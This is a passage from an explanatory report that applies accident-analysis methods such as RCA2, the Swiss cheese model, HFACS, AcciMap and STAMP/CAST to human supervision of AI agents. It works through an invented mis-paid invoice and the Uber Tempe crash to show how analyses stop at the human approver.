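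*Our first review* found that when teams in Hong Kong's public hospitals named staff behaviour as a root cause, they generally recommended discussing the incident at a meeting, or retraining or reminding the staff.

These figures are good evidence that hospitals using root-cause analysis often end up trying to correct people, but weaker evidence that the method is to blame. None of the studies gave the same incidents to similar teams using a different method, and the strength ratings are predictions about which remedies will work. Peerally and colleagues point out that local staff, not expert investigators, usually carry out these analyses, and to strict deadlines. The same teams might do no better with another method. According to the nursing journal American Nurse, however, hospitals' reports suggest that root-cause analysis has helped shift blame from individuals to systems, though there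 is no robust evidence that it has made patients safer.

### RCA2 and the cause behind the error

Supporters of root-cause analysis have tried to repair it. The best-known attempt is the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015). RCA2 stands for "root cause analysis and action". The guidance treats individual performance as "a symptom of larger systems-based issues" and forbids hospitals to use the findings to punish staff. It recommends teams of four to six people, none of whom took part in the event, and calls for senior managers to check that the proposed remedies are strong.

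RCA2 also includes five rules for writing down causes, and two of them apply directly to a human supervisor. Every human error must have a preceding cause, and a breach of procedure must have one too, so it cannot be a root cause. Under these rules, an analyst could not end the phone chain where it ends in the table.

For the clerk who approved the $480,000 payment, the extra step would probably be enough. The analyst would have to ask why she missed the error and would soon find that the approval window did not show the amount. The Tempe case is harder. An analyst could trace Vasquez's phone use to the lonely, repetitive job, but could also write that she had not taken the phone policy seriously and recommend more training. The rules require another step but do not say what kind of cause to look for. They do not require anyone to ask what the supervisor knew, what she could see and control,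 or how much time she had.

Under another of the five rules, a failure to act is a cause only if the person had a duty to act. This excludes a bystander's inaction as a cause but not a human supervisor's, because the supervisor always has such a duty.

Organisations can also avoid the rules, because RCA2 tells each one to define "blameworthy" events and deal with them elsewhere, for instance through its disciplinary system. The NTSB described one of Vasquez's looks away from the road as deliberate. A manager who agreed could send the whole case there, and nobody would investigate what had caused her behaviour. The exclusion is reasonable for an act such as sabotage, but people often disagree about whether a distracted supervisor is blameworthy.

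The other main repair is to rank remedies by strength. The strongest are physical changes and forcing functions, which block an action until the user has met some condition. For example, a payment system might not send money until the clerk has typed in the amount. The weakest are training, new policies, warnings and double checks. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* gives the example of a double check in which one person calculates a dose and another reviews the calculation. A clerk who approves an agent's payments does much the same job as that reviewer. By this ranking, a company that responds to an agent's mistake by adding a human approver has chosen one of the weakest remedies.

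The ranking makes a poor remedy easier to spot, but the standard based on it is easy to meet. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement advises that every analysis include at least one strong or intermediate action. Only about one in seven of the Victorian analyses had only weak recommendations, yet 72 per cent had no strong ones.

It is unclear how much RCA2 has changed investigations in practice. Bowditch and colleagues studied investigations from seven or eight years after its publication and still rated few recommendations as strong, but they did not report RCA2 results separately. Hospitals can adopt only part of RCA2. *The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis* (Behrhorst, Gale and Van, 2025) presents this flexibility as an advantage and notes that some organisations may begin with just the system for deciding which incidents to investigate. Those organisations could say they were using RCA2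 without applying its rule about human error.

### Blameless post-mortems

Software companies have a similar practice, the blameless post-mortem. After an outage, the engineers involved write down what they did, what they saw and what they expected to happen, on the understanding that nobody will punish them for it. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, defended the practice in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), arguing that engineers who fear punishment will hide the details others need to understand the failure. He later recommended asking "how" instead of "why", because asking "why" too easily leads people to ask who was responsible.

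A promise not to punish addresses one of Rasmussen's reasons for stopping, a lack of evidence. An honest account from the clerk would include the missing amount and the three hundred payments a day, neither of which appears in a log of her clicks. The promise does less about the other reasons. A team can leave out the clerk's name and still record that "the approver missed the error" and recommend a reminder to approvers, because the explanation is familiar and the remedy is easy. The promise also binds only the company that makes it, so a supervisor who expects a lawsuit or a prosecution still has reason to keep quiet.

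## Does the Swiss cheese model treat the supervisor as one more faulty layer?

James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, complained that people who favour blaming individuals often look no further once they have identified an unsafe act on the front line. He offered the Swiss cheese model as part of an alternative. Whether the model moves attention away from a human supervisor depends on which version of it the analyst has in mind and how they turn it into a procedure.

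### Layers, holes and latent conditions

In Reason's model, several layers of defence stand between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Others are people, such as pilots and control-room operators, or procedures. Every layer has weaknesses, so Reason compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually occurs only when holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard through.

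The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a slip, a mistake or a breach of procedure, and its effect is usually brief. A latent condition is a weakness left by an earlier decision of a designer, a procedure writer or a senior manager, and it may lie dormant for years. Some latent conditions, such as time pressure and understaffing, provoke errors, while others create a lasting hole in a defence, such as an alarm that nobody trusts.

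In the invented case of the $480,000 payment, the clerk's click is an active failure. The missing amount in the approval window is a lasting hole, and the manager's three hundred payments a day are a condition that provokes errors. The agent's misreading of the decimal point is harder to place, because Reason defined active failures as the acts of people. On his definition, the misreading is part of the hazard, so the clerk's click is the only active failure in the case.

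### How the picture changed

Reason drew his model several times, and the drawings put the front-line operator in different places. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the first drawing to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. In the version Reason published in 1990, only the last plane represented defences. The earlier planes represented the parts of any productive organisation: senior decision-makers, line managers, preconditions such as equipment and trained staff, and the work itself. A poor decision at the top could affect each later plane and result in an operator's error.

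A 1993 variant added a second path, directly from management decisions to the defences. Reason had studied accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and concluded that a catastrophe could happen without any active error. On Wreathall's advice, he also replaced "latent errors" with "latent conditions", because a decision can create a weakness without having been a mistake. By 1997 his drawing represented the organisation only by its defences. He thought it was often very hard to separate the productive parts of a system from the protective ones, since people such as pilots and train drivers are both.

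Rob Lee, then head of Australia's air-safety investigation bureau, came up with the cheese image. Reason used it in 2000 for medical readers who knew less about human factors. Every slice in this version is a defence, and the diagram doesn't show the distinction his text makes between active failures and latent conditions.

In the 2000 picture, a human supervisor is one more slice with holes, drawn just like an alarm. Behind the supervisor are more barriers, whereas the 1990 drawing put managers behind the operator. Reason still directs readers to the managers in his article, but many people know the picture without the article. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey in which Perneger showed the diagram without text to health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model. Only 30 per cent identified an active error as one of the holes.

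### Why a human check is not an independent layer

Picturing the layers as a row of slices also encourages people to multiply their failure rates. Suppose an agent errs in 1 action in 100 and an alert reviewer misses 1 error in 10. Multiplying 1/100 by 1/10 gives harm in 1 action in 1,000, so the human check seems to make the agent ten times safer.

The calculation is correct only if it uses the reviewer's miss rate for this agent's errors, measured after the reviewer has seen the agent's record of success. Automation complacency, the decline in a person's checking when an automated system is usually right, raises that rate. If long success leads the same reviewer to miss 6 errors in 10, harm gets through 6 times in 1,000. For a clerk with three hundred payments a day, bad payments would increase from about one every three days to nearly two a day.

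The table works out four cases with these invented rates. It assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct action.

| Agent's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Harmful actions per 100,000 | Share of actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 6 in 10 | 600 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 99.91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 in 10 | 60 | 99.96% |

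Improving the agent can therefore reduce harm less than its owner expects. Suppose the developer cuts the agent's errors from 1,000 to 100, and the reviewer, who now sees hardly any errors, goes from missing 1 in 10 to missing 6 in 10. Harmful actions fall from 100 to 60, a cut of 40 per cent. The cut would have been 90 per cent if the reviewer had still missed only 1 in 10. If the reviewer stopped checking altogether, there would be 100 harmful actions, as many as before the agent improved.

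A manager who sees a very high approval rate cannot tell whether the agent is excellent or the reviewer has stopped reading. With the less accurate agent, the alert reviewer approves 99.1 per cent of actions and the complacent one 99.6 per cent, but the complacent reviewer lets through six times as much harm. The company could check whether the reviewer is alert by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewer catches. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's own, since a reviewer may spot an absurd total and still miss a plausible but wrong account number.

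The evidence supports the direction of the change better than it supports any particular rate. Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues (2006), in *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*, note that highly reliable automation can make pilots complacent enough to follow its instructions against common sense. At Tempe, Vasquez was looking down about a third of the time, and most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom watched their coding agents run. Neither finding gives a miss rate for people who approve agents' requests, so the 6 in 10 is only an illustration.

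Layers can also fail together because they share information. If the approval window shows only what the agent extracted from an invoice, a wrong account number will look as plausible as a correct one, and the clerk can catch it only by opening the invoice. Vasquez had an advantage over the clerk because she could see the road without the software's help.

A single decision can also weaken several layers. When Uber took the second operator out of its cars, it removed one layer and probably weakened the other. Volvo's automatic braking would have been much closer to an independent layer, because it didn't depend on anyone's attention.

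Reason's model can treat the Uber decision as a latent condition that opens holes in more than one layer. Complacency is harder to fit into the model. A reviewer becomes complacent because the layer before them has worked so well, and the model doesn't represent how one layer's success can weaken the next.

### How an analyst codes a case with HFACS

Reason did not define the holes precisely enough for an investigator to look for them. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), tried to define them for aviation. They built HFACS from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and then refined it with data from other military and civilian organizations. It has four levels, which later versions divide into 19 categories.

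| Level | Categories | The clerk's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based, decision and perceptual errors; routine and exceptional violations | She approved the payment without noticing the error (skill-based error) |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Mental state, physical state, and physical or mental limitations; teamwork and personal readiness; physical and technological environment | The window did not show the amount (technological environment); three hundred payments left too little time for each (limitations) |
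| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations | The manager set the daily number (planned inappropriate operations) |
| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; operational process | The company bought an agent that misread invoices (resource management) |

The analyst starts with the unsafe act and works backwards, assigning each causal factor to a level and then to a category within it. An act is a violation if the person wilfully disregarded a rule, and otherwise an error. Skill-based errors are failures of attention, memory or technique in a practised action. In a decision error, the person carries out a plan as intended, but the plan is wrong for the situation. Perceptual errors come from misjudging sensory information. Analysts could disagree about the clerk's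 click, which one might classify as a lapse of attention and another as a decision made without the necessary information.

The name of the third HFACS level, "unsafe supervision", is misleading here because it refers to managers who supervise staff. A person who watches an AI system counts as an operator, so the clerk's lapse belongs at the lowest level. Someone who searched an HFACS database under "unsafe supervision" for failures of AI oversight would instead find poor rosters and missing training.

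HFACS has categories for most flaws in the design of oversight. An analyst can record missing information under technological environment, lack of time under limitations or operational process, and poor training under inadequate supervision. Lack of authority fits less well, though organisational climate covers how a company delegates it. But an entry is still valid if the analyst codes only the supervisor's click and leaves the upper levels empty.

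The one exception is a routine violation, a habitual breach that people in authority tolerate, such as driving slightly over the speed limit. Shappell and Wiegmann explicitly require an analyst who finds one to continue past the last human and look further up the chain for whoever failed to enforce the rule. This requirement doesn't apply to an exceptional violation, which is neither typical of the person nor condoned by management, so how the analyst classifies a violation can decide whether the search continues. That classification depends on evidence about what the person and her managers usually did, which an inquiry into a single event may not have collected.

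Shappell and Wiegmann list complacency among adverse mental states, with overconfidence and misplaced motivation, and call such attitudes "pernicious". This raises a similar difficulty, because an analyst who codes a reviewer as complacent may not ask whether the job produced the complacency.

### Where HFACS puts Vasquez and Uber

Stanton applied HFACS to the Tempe crash, working from the NTSB's preliminary report. His analysis has 12 entries, sorted here by the person or thing each concerns.

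| Level | Driver | Uber and its system | Pedestrian and road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Lost awareness of the road; allegedly watched a show on her phone (routine violation) | | Did not use the crossing |
| Preconditions | Had conflicting tasks | Volvo's safety system disabled; obstacle misclassified | Pedestrian intoxicated; paving looked like a crossing; sign unlit |
| Unsafe supervision | | Gave the driver too many tasks; did not identify drivers' risky behaviour when planning the tests | |
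| Organisational influences | | Did not identify risky behaviour in the testing programme | |

Stanton's HFACS analysis has more entries for Uber than for Vasquez, and one of Uber's, the excess of tasks, is a flaw in the design of oversight. The analysis clearly shows that HFACS can assign causes beyond the last human involved.

The placement of the entries is more doubtful. The disabled braking is listed under the technological environment, as a feature of the driver's surroundings. At the organisational level, Stanton describes it as risky behaviour by engineers that Uber had failed to identify. The NTSB's final report later described the disabling as a deliberate design choice, so an analyst with that report could code it as a decision by the company.

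The final report would strengthen another entry, Stanton's classification of Uber's failure to identify drivers' risky behaviour as "failure to correct a problem". Shappell and Wiegmann reserve that category for problems the managers knew about. Uber had already caught operators breaking its phone rule, so it knew of the problem, at least in general.

HFACS itself has two gaps. Its levels end at the organisation, so it has no place for Arizona's weak regulation. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) added a group of outside influences to cover such causes. HFACS also puts the software's misclassification in the same category as badly designed switches and displays. That category may be adequate for a faulty sensor, but it is a poor fit for the decision of an agent that makes plans and acts on them. At least one newer framework for agent incidents borrows from HFACS.

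### What HFACS studies count

When analysts apply HFACS to many accidents, they usually attribute most of the causes to operators. Shappell and colleagues had six pilots code 1,020 US commercial aviation accidents from 1990 to 2002, with at least two pilots working separately on each. Skill-based errors contributed to 56.5 per cent of the accidents, decision errors to 36.7 per cent and violations to 23.1 per cent. The three organisational categories together contributed to at most 5.7 per cent, the four categories of unsafe supervision together to at most 4.5 per cent, and the technological environment to 1.5 per cent. The pilots recorded no failures to correct a known problem.

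These figures reflect the original investigations as much as the accidents. Shappell and colleagues told the pilots to code only the causes that the NTSB had named, so the counts depend on the NTSB's stop rule. The researchers also left out accidents without an error by aircrew or supervisors, which could exclude some that were purely organisational. Most reports lacked the detail to separate routine violations from exceptional ones, so the researchers merged the two. That removed the distinction that the instruction to look further up the chain depends on.

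Shappell and colleagues themselves wondered whether investigators were under-reporting management's role. They cited a 2005 study by Gaur of 48 civil aviation accidents in India, which attributed 52 per cent at least partly to organisational influences and 25 per cent to unsafe supervision. The Indian sample is small and mixes several kinds of flying. Most of the American accidents involved commuter and air-taxi flights, some of them by small operators with less management to examine. But a ninefold gap at the organisational level is hard to explain by differences between airlines alone, and some of it probably reflects what investigators looked for.

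Other methods share HFACS's tilt towards the front line. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?*, reviewed 73 studies, of which 43 used HFACS and the rest AcciMap, STAMP or a fourth method, FRAM. Overall, the studies found more contributory factors at the lower levels, among equipment, staff and operating processes, than among managers, regulators and governments. There may really be more causes at the lower levels, but evidence about the front line is also easier to get, as with the cabin video of Vasquez.

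### Objections and replies

Critics of the Swiss cheese model object mainly that it treats accidents as linear sequences. Larouzee and Le Coze report that Erik Hollnagel classed it as "complex linear", meaning that latent conditions and unsafe acts add up in sequence and the remedy is always a stronger defence. Sidney Dekker warned that people who think this way will check each component and neglect the system as a whole. Kroll and colleagues argue more generally in their article on AI that accidents arise from a system's structure and internal interactions, which a simple chain of causes cannot capture.

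Complacency tests this objection well because it can form a loop, which an arrow through a row of slices cannot represent. When the agent succeeds, the reviewer checks less and reports fewer errors. The manager sees a clean record and raises the reviewer's daily quota, which leaves even less time to check.

Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics attack only the 2000 diagram. A 1995 version had feedback arrows and described an accident as a loss of control, and all the versions direct attention to senior decision-makers as well as front-line staff. This is a fair defence of Reason's work as a whole, but it is less helpful to an analyst who has only the 2000 diagram, since the 1995 version seems not to have been used since.

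Kroll and colleagues also write that in the Swiss cheese model "failure is assumed to be random". Nancy Leveson had earlier written that the model assumes the barriers are independent and the holes line up somewhat randomly. Reason's own text does not support the charge of randomness. In the 2000 article he wrote that mishaps, "far from being random", fall into recurrent patterns, and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people, which is close to the definition of an oversight design flaw. The ATSB's *Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System as a predictive model* also found strong positive relationships between factors at different levels, as one would expect if conditions at higher levels open holes at lower ones. The objection does apply, however, to anyone who multiplies the failure rates of slices without checking whether they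 are independent.

The most important objection for a human supervisor is that the analysis starts from an unsafe act. Leveson called the model another version of Heinrich's domino model from the 1930s, one that treats an operator's unsafe act as the final event and ignores other active failures. Larouzee and Le Coze answer that she misread the model, because its final event is the accident. That corrects her wording, but most of her point stands because the last thing before the accident in HFACS is always something a person did. Reason gave a better answer in 2008, when he wrote that unsafe acts on the front line are common but "not essential". An analyst who accepts this can begin with the agent's action, or with the missing amount, and come to the clerk later. HFACS is less useful for this, because it classifies human failures and the clerk is the only human at its lowest level.

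Some critics have had the opposite worry. In 2004 Young and colleagues warned that investigations based on the model could turn into a witch-hunt for "latent offenders" when ordinary human error was the main factor. Reason himself had suggested in 1997 that the search for distant causes might have gone too far. Defenders of the NTSB's finding against Vasquez could make the same argument. But the model does not require an analyst to excuse her, and a latent condition such as the unwatched camera can exist whether or not she was at fault.

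Larouzee and Le Coze add that some of the critics had rival methods to promote, just as Reason and Wreathall had their own consulting firm. That may explain why the dispute was so heated, but it doesn't show who is right. Reason did not defend the model as a testable theory and thought practical usefulness mattered more. The magazine Flight Safety Australia credits the model with reducing the tendency to punish health workers for inadvertent mistakes, which would be an achievement.

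## Can AcciMap trace a supervisor's failure back to those who designed the job?

Unlike HFACS, AcciMap covers government decisions, such as Arizona's choice to let Uber test without special permits. Rasmussen came to this wider view gradually. He began by designing control systems for hazardous plants. After reading accident records, he studied first the operators, then the managers who planned their work, and finally the law.

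### Levels, pressures and drift

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, treated safety as a control problem that involves a whole society. His framework has six levels: government, regulators and associations, the company, its management, the staff, and the work itself. Legislators pass laws, regulators turn them into rules, and companies turn the rules into policies and plans. Work logs, incident reports and safety reviews should carry information about what is happening back up the levels.

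The levels change at different speeds, with technology changing fastest, management more slowly, and the law slowest. Rasmussen reported that regulators typically need six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. A company could replace the model behind an AI agent many times in that period.

Nobody can specify a job completely, so people always have some freedom in how they do it. Rasmussen thought two pressures shape how they use that freedom. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for ways to reduce their effort. Together, these move the work towards the boundary of safe operation, a process usually called drift. In the invented payment case, the manager might raise the clerk's daily quota while the clerk learns to check only the supplier's name.

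People rarely notice drift, because a hazardous system usually has several defences and nothing happens when someone weakens one of them. Whether a shortcut is safe depends on what people in other departments have done to the other defences. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment, the ferry had exceeded its limits for trucks and passengers, and managers had pushed to save time and moved the ship to a port with a different berth. The people making these decisions were each trying to be cost-effective in their own part of the business, and none could see the whole system.

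Uber's removal of the second operator, which let it run more cars, fits this pattern fairly well. Rasmussen argued that if someone had removed the "root cause" of such an accident, something else would very likely have caused an accident later. That is plausible at Tempe, because Uber's software did not expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk and another lone driver might have been looking at the tablet.

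He also observed that workers almost never follow rules exactly, so after an accident an inquiry can easily find someone who broke a rule by following normal practice. This is only a partial defence of Vasquez, because the published evidence does not show that streaming a show, which broke the phone rule, was normal practice among Uber's operators.

Rasmussen had limited faith in safety campaigns because they counter the other pressures only while they last. He preferred to show workers where the boundary was and let them practise working near it. For the clerk, that could mean a warning whenever she approved payments faster than anyone could read the invoices.

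### From a list of actors to recommendations

*Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) sets out the original AcciMap procedure. One of its examples is a truck that slid into a ditch and spilled oil into a stream connected to a town's water supply. The map has the snow and the narrow road near the bottom and national transport policy at the top.

Their description was general, and later researchers have added detail. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* lists ten steps in the latest guidelines, from setting the scope to a final check by subject experts. The main work comes down to four tasks:

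1. **List the actors.** The analyst draws an actor map, which places every person or organisation that could have influenced the accident at its level.
2. **Place the factors by level.** The analyst considers what each actor did or failed to do, and writes it in a box at that actor's level. The physical setting and the sequence of events go at the bottom.
3. **Draw the links.** Arrows show which factors led to which others.
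4. **Write recommendations.** The analyst looks for changes at every level.

*The AcciMap approach*, a guide from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, sets the strictest rules for the last two tasks. An arrow from one factor to another means the second would probably not have happened without the first. Every chain must reach at least the organisational level, and every recommendation must identify who is responsible for carrying it out.

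The rule about chains is a written stop rule. An analyst who follows it cannot leave a human supervisor's failure, such as "the operator failed to monitor the road", at the top of a chain. HFACS has a similar requirement only for routine violations.

### The map of the Tempe crash

Stanton used eight levels for the Tempe crash, adding national and international committees above government. His actor map has 19 entries, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to the road sign. The AcciMap built from it contains 39 decisions, actions and events.

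The top of the map shows that neither ISO nor SAE, the engineers' association that writes vehicle standards, had issued technical standards that could guide Uber on interfaces, safety or testing. Uber had planned to test in California, where it argued that a car with a driver on board needed no test permit. The state's regulators disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in his state, perhaps because he expected investment to follow. Uber, which was competing to release the first fully autonomous car, moved its programme there.

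The decisions that shaped the car and the job appear below these. They include disabling the Volvo's automatic braking, having operators work eight-hour shifts alone and giving them a task on a tablet. The lower levels show that Vasquez glanced at the road only occasionally, looked up late and grabbed the wheel too late. Other boxes cover Herzberg's route.

The table follows one chain, the one that passes through the design of Vasquez's job, and gives a recommendation of Stanton's for each level.

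| Level | Link in the chain | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| International | No ISO standard for testing automated cars | Write one, for example requiring two testers in each car |
| National committees | No SAE standard either | Write national standards for road tests |
| Government | Arizona's governor encouraged Uber to test there | Pass laws on road testing and require permits |
| Regulators | California's regulators had revoked Uber's registrations | Enforce the new laws and permits |
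| Company | Uber set up its test programme in Arizona | Analyse the driver's tasks and workload, and the human and technical risks |
| Technical and operational management | Drivers worked eight-hour shifts alone, with two tasks | Split the tasks between two drivers, who swap regularly |
| Driving | Vasquez glanced at the road intermittently and intervened too late | Keep one driver's eyes on the road at all times |
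| Equipment | Her phone was streaming a show | Put phones in the glovebox before the car moves |

An analyst who looked no further than the supervisor's phone use would probably have produced only the last recommendation. The two above it would change the job, and the company-level one would have required Uber to study the job before giving it to anyone.

The upper links are weaker. A standard might have required a second tester, but Uber could have ignored it unless a government had made it binding. The dispute over permits passes the but-for test, because Herzberg would almost certainly have lived if Uber had stayed in California. But pedestrians there would then have faced the same car with the same lone driver. The dispute helps explain why the accident happened in Tempe, but does little to explain why the supervision failed.

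Like Stanton's fault tree, the map predates the NTSB's final report, so it attributes the failure to brake only to the disabled Volvo system.

### What the analyst still has to think of

AcciMap makes it easy to name regulators and managers, because the analyst starts with a diagram that has space for them. *Actor Map and AcciMap* (Stanton and Salmon, 2020) presents this as a shift of focus away from the driver and the pedestrian. The diagram also makes gaps easy to see, since an empty level prompts the analyst to ask who should have been there.

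But no step requires the analyst to ask what the supervisor knew, what she could see, or how much authority and time she had. Suppose an analyst maps the $480,000 payment and writes "clerk approved the payment without noticing the error". The analyst asks how that came about, adds "manager set three hundred payments a day", and has reached the organisational level. The chain is then complete by HPOG's rule, but the map doesn't show that the amount was missing from the approval window. HPOG's guide lists poor design and inadequate information flow among its examples of causes, which might lead an analyst to think of the approval window, but it also lists inattention and inadequate training.

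The Tempe map includes a flaw in the interface, the lack of an alert to warn the driver of obstacles, but none of Stanton's 21 recommendations is for Uber to add one. The closest are to leave the car's built-in safety systems on and to develop standards for automation, with a head-up interface as an example. Stanton acknowledges that AcciMap highlights decisions more than the factors influencing them and does not specifically identify cognitive factors.

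The actor map offers some protection. If it includes the designer of the approval window, the analyst has to consider what that designer did or failed to do, and should then notice the missing amount. However, as Stanton notes, the analyst chooses the actors. Starting from a ready-made list can limit this discretion. *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation* did this by using an existing actor map of Bangladesh to study a collision at a level crossing. A list for AI agents would need to include at least the model's developer, the designer of the supervisor's screen and whoever set the supervisor's workload.

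Identifying the decision-makers was only the first step in Rasmussen's plan. He then wanted to know what each was trying to achieve, what information they had about the state of the system, whether they were capable of controlling it and whether they were committed to safety. He warned that no control system performs better than "its measuring channel". Rasmussen and Svedung added interviews and an "InfoMap", a diagram of who tells whom what, to find weak links in communication. An analyst who did all this for the clerk would learn that the amount never reached her. The ten steps in the recent guidelines include the actor map but not the InfoMap or Rasmussen's questions, so someone can complete an AcciMap correctly without asking them.

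The finished map also does not show drift, although drift is central to Rasmussen's theory. A map could include both the clerk's daily quota and her habit of checking only names, but not how each changed over the months. HPOG tells analysts to point every arrow down towards the outcome, so the map cannot show the loop in which an agent's success makes its reviewer complacent. Stanton suggests combining AcciMap with causal loop diagrams, which show how factors reinforce or counteract one another. Hulme and colleagues reviewed a set of studies, 20 of which used AcciMap, and found that most supplemented their main method with another approach.

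### If everyone contributed, who has to act?

A map with 39 boxes can look like a way of excusing everybody. If ISO, two states, Uber's engineers, the city's planners and the driver all contributed, each can blame the others, and a manager with a limited budget does not know where to start.

Some evidence supports the worry about responsibility. *From safety science to operational reality* reports discussions with investigators who make national recommendations on patient safety. They address a recommendation to a system, but it has to reach a particular person with the authority and resources to act on it. One investigator complained of spending "half my time" working out whom to speak to in large national bodies. The problem therefore arises with systems-based recommendations whether or not the investigators have drawn an AcciMap.

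Rasmussen and Svedung would reply that they aimed the map at improving systems, "not at allocation of responsibility". This answers critics who ask whom to punish, but not those who ask who will fix the approval window. HPOG's rule that every recommendation must identify a responsible party is a better answer. *Diffused responsibility*, an article about AI systems that advise doctors, supports the rule by arguing more generally that sharing responsibility among many people creates gaps only when nobody manages the sharing. Stanton's recommendations follow the rule only in part. They name Uber and the city's planners, but they call for new laws without identifying which legislature should pass them. The actor map already lists Arizona's state government, so this would be easy to correct.

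Deciding what to fix first is harder, because the map gives a phone in the glovebox the same weight as a national law. Stanton proposes combining the maps of many collisions to see which actors and events recur, so that safety bodies can concentrate on those. Combining maps would need a shared classification of factors, and the most common factors may not be the cheapest or easiest to change. It also doesn't help a company that has had only one accident. Such a company could borrow healthcare's ranking of remedies by strength, which would put working emergency brakes well above a rule about phones.

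Stanton argues that safety bodies have to act at every level. Under Rasmussen's theory, fixing only one factor may not be enough, because the conditions for another accident would remain. This applies even though the but-for test seems to support a single fix, since removing any one necessary factor would have saved Herzberg. A remedy deserves priority if it would also work on other nights and with other drivers, which favours a second operator over a phone ban.

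## What do STAMP, CAST and STPA ask about the supervisor?

Rasmussen wanted to know what information each decision-maker had, but an analyst can complete an AcciMap without finding out. It is much harder to leave this out when using methods based on STAMP, the accident model that Nancy Leveson of MIT published in 2004. Stanton traces STAMP and AcciMap to the same theory of Rasmussen's, and both cover every level from equipment up to government. But an AcciMap connects decisions and events with arrows, while a STAMP diagram shows who or what controls each part of a system and what information the controller gets back.

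### Accidents in which no part failed

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. People keep a system safe by enforcing constraints on it, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and accidents happen when the controls are too weak to enforce them. Engineers have traditionally seen an accident as a chain of failures, which they prevent by making parts more reliable or by putting barriers between one failure and the next. In Leveson's account, a broken valve can still be a cause, but so can a valve, a program or a person that does exactly what the design required.

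Leveson and Thomas (2018) give examples in their STPA handbook. The Mars Polar Lander had to shut off its descent engines as soon as its legs touched the ground. Its leg sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, so the software registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Washington state, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars on moving ferries, which then could not unload until enough tow trucks arrived.

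In the invented case of the $480,000 payment, an analyst looking for a failed part would find the agent's misreading and the clerk's lapse. An analyst using STAMP starts with a constraint, such as "the company must not pay more than it owes", and looks for whatever was supposed to enforce it.

### The control structure around the clerk

A control structure is a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system, with commands going down and feedback coming up. Each controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its belief about the state of the thing it controls. A person's process model is a mental picture, while a program's may be a few stored values. Feedback keeps the model up to date. The model can be wrong from the start, for instance through poor training, or become wrong because feedback is missing, late or incorrect.

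The payment case has three control loops, one above another:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, through the manager | Clerk | Approve three hundred payments a day | Number of payments approved |
| Clerk | AI agent | Approve or reject | Supplier's name and invoice number |
| AI agent | Payment system | Amount, payee and account | Confirmation that the payment is ready |

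All three process models were wrong when the clerk clicked to approve the payment. The agent had stored the wrong amount, $480,000, the clerk thought the payment was ordinary, and the manager thought the clerk was checking each one. The clerk could not have noticed the error from the window because it did not show the amount. The manager could not have learned from a count of approvals whether the clerk was checking the payments.

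An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard. This can happen in four ways: the controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, withholds one that is needed, gives one at the wrong time, or applies one for too short or too long a time. The clerk gave an approval that she should have withheld.

Leveson also describes each loop in terms of the controller's responsibility, authority and accountability, three ideas from management. Authority consists of the commands the controller can give, and accountability depends partly on feedback. The clerk was responsible for stopping bad payments and had the authority to reject any one of them, but she couldn't slow the queue.

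The parts of a control loop correspond closely to Passi and Singh's four conditions for supervision. Knowledge corresponds to the supervisor's process model, observation to the feedback she gets, control to the commands she can give, and timely intervention to when she can give them. An analyst who fills in every part of the clerk's loop will therefore have looked for most kinds of flaws in the design of oversight. HFACS and AcciMap also have places to record these flaws, but analysts can more easily leave those places blank.

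A control loop can represent complacency better than the Swiss cheese model can, because it shows each correct payment as feedback that strengthens the clerk's belief in the agent. But the diagram has no label for a job so dull that nobody could keep checking, so the analyst has to think of that when explaining the clerk's decision.

### The five steps of CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the method for use after an accident. Walsh and Schulker (2025), data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, follow five steps in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*.

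1. **Assemble the basic information.** The analyst identifies the loss, the hazard that led to it, the constraint that should have prevented the hazard, and the events leading up to the loss.
2. **Model the control structure.**
3. **Analyse each controller.** The analyst records what the controller was responsible for, what it did, and why.
4. **Look for flaws in the whole structure,** such as missing feedback or poor coordination.
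5. **Recommend improvements.**

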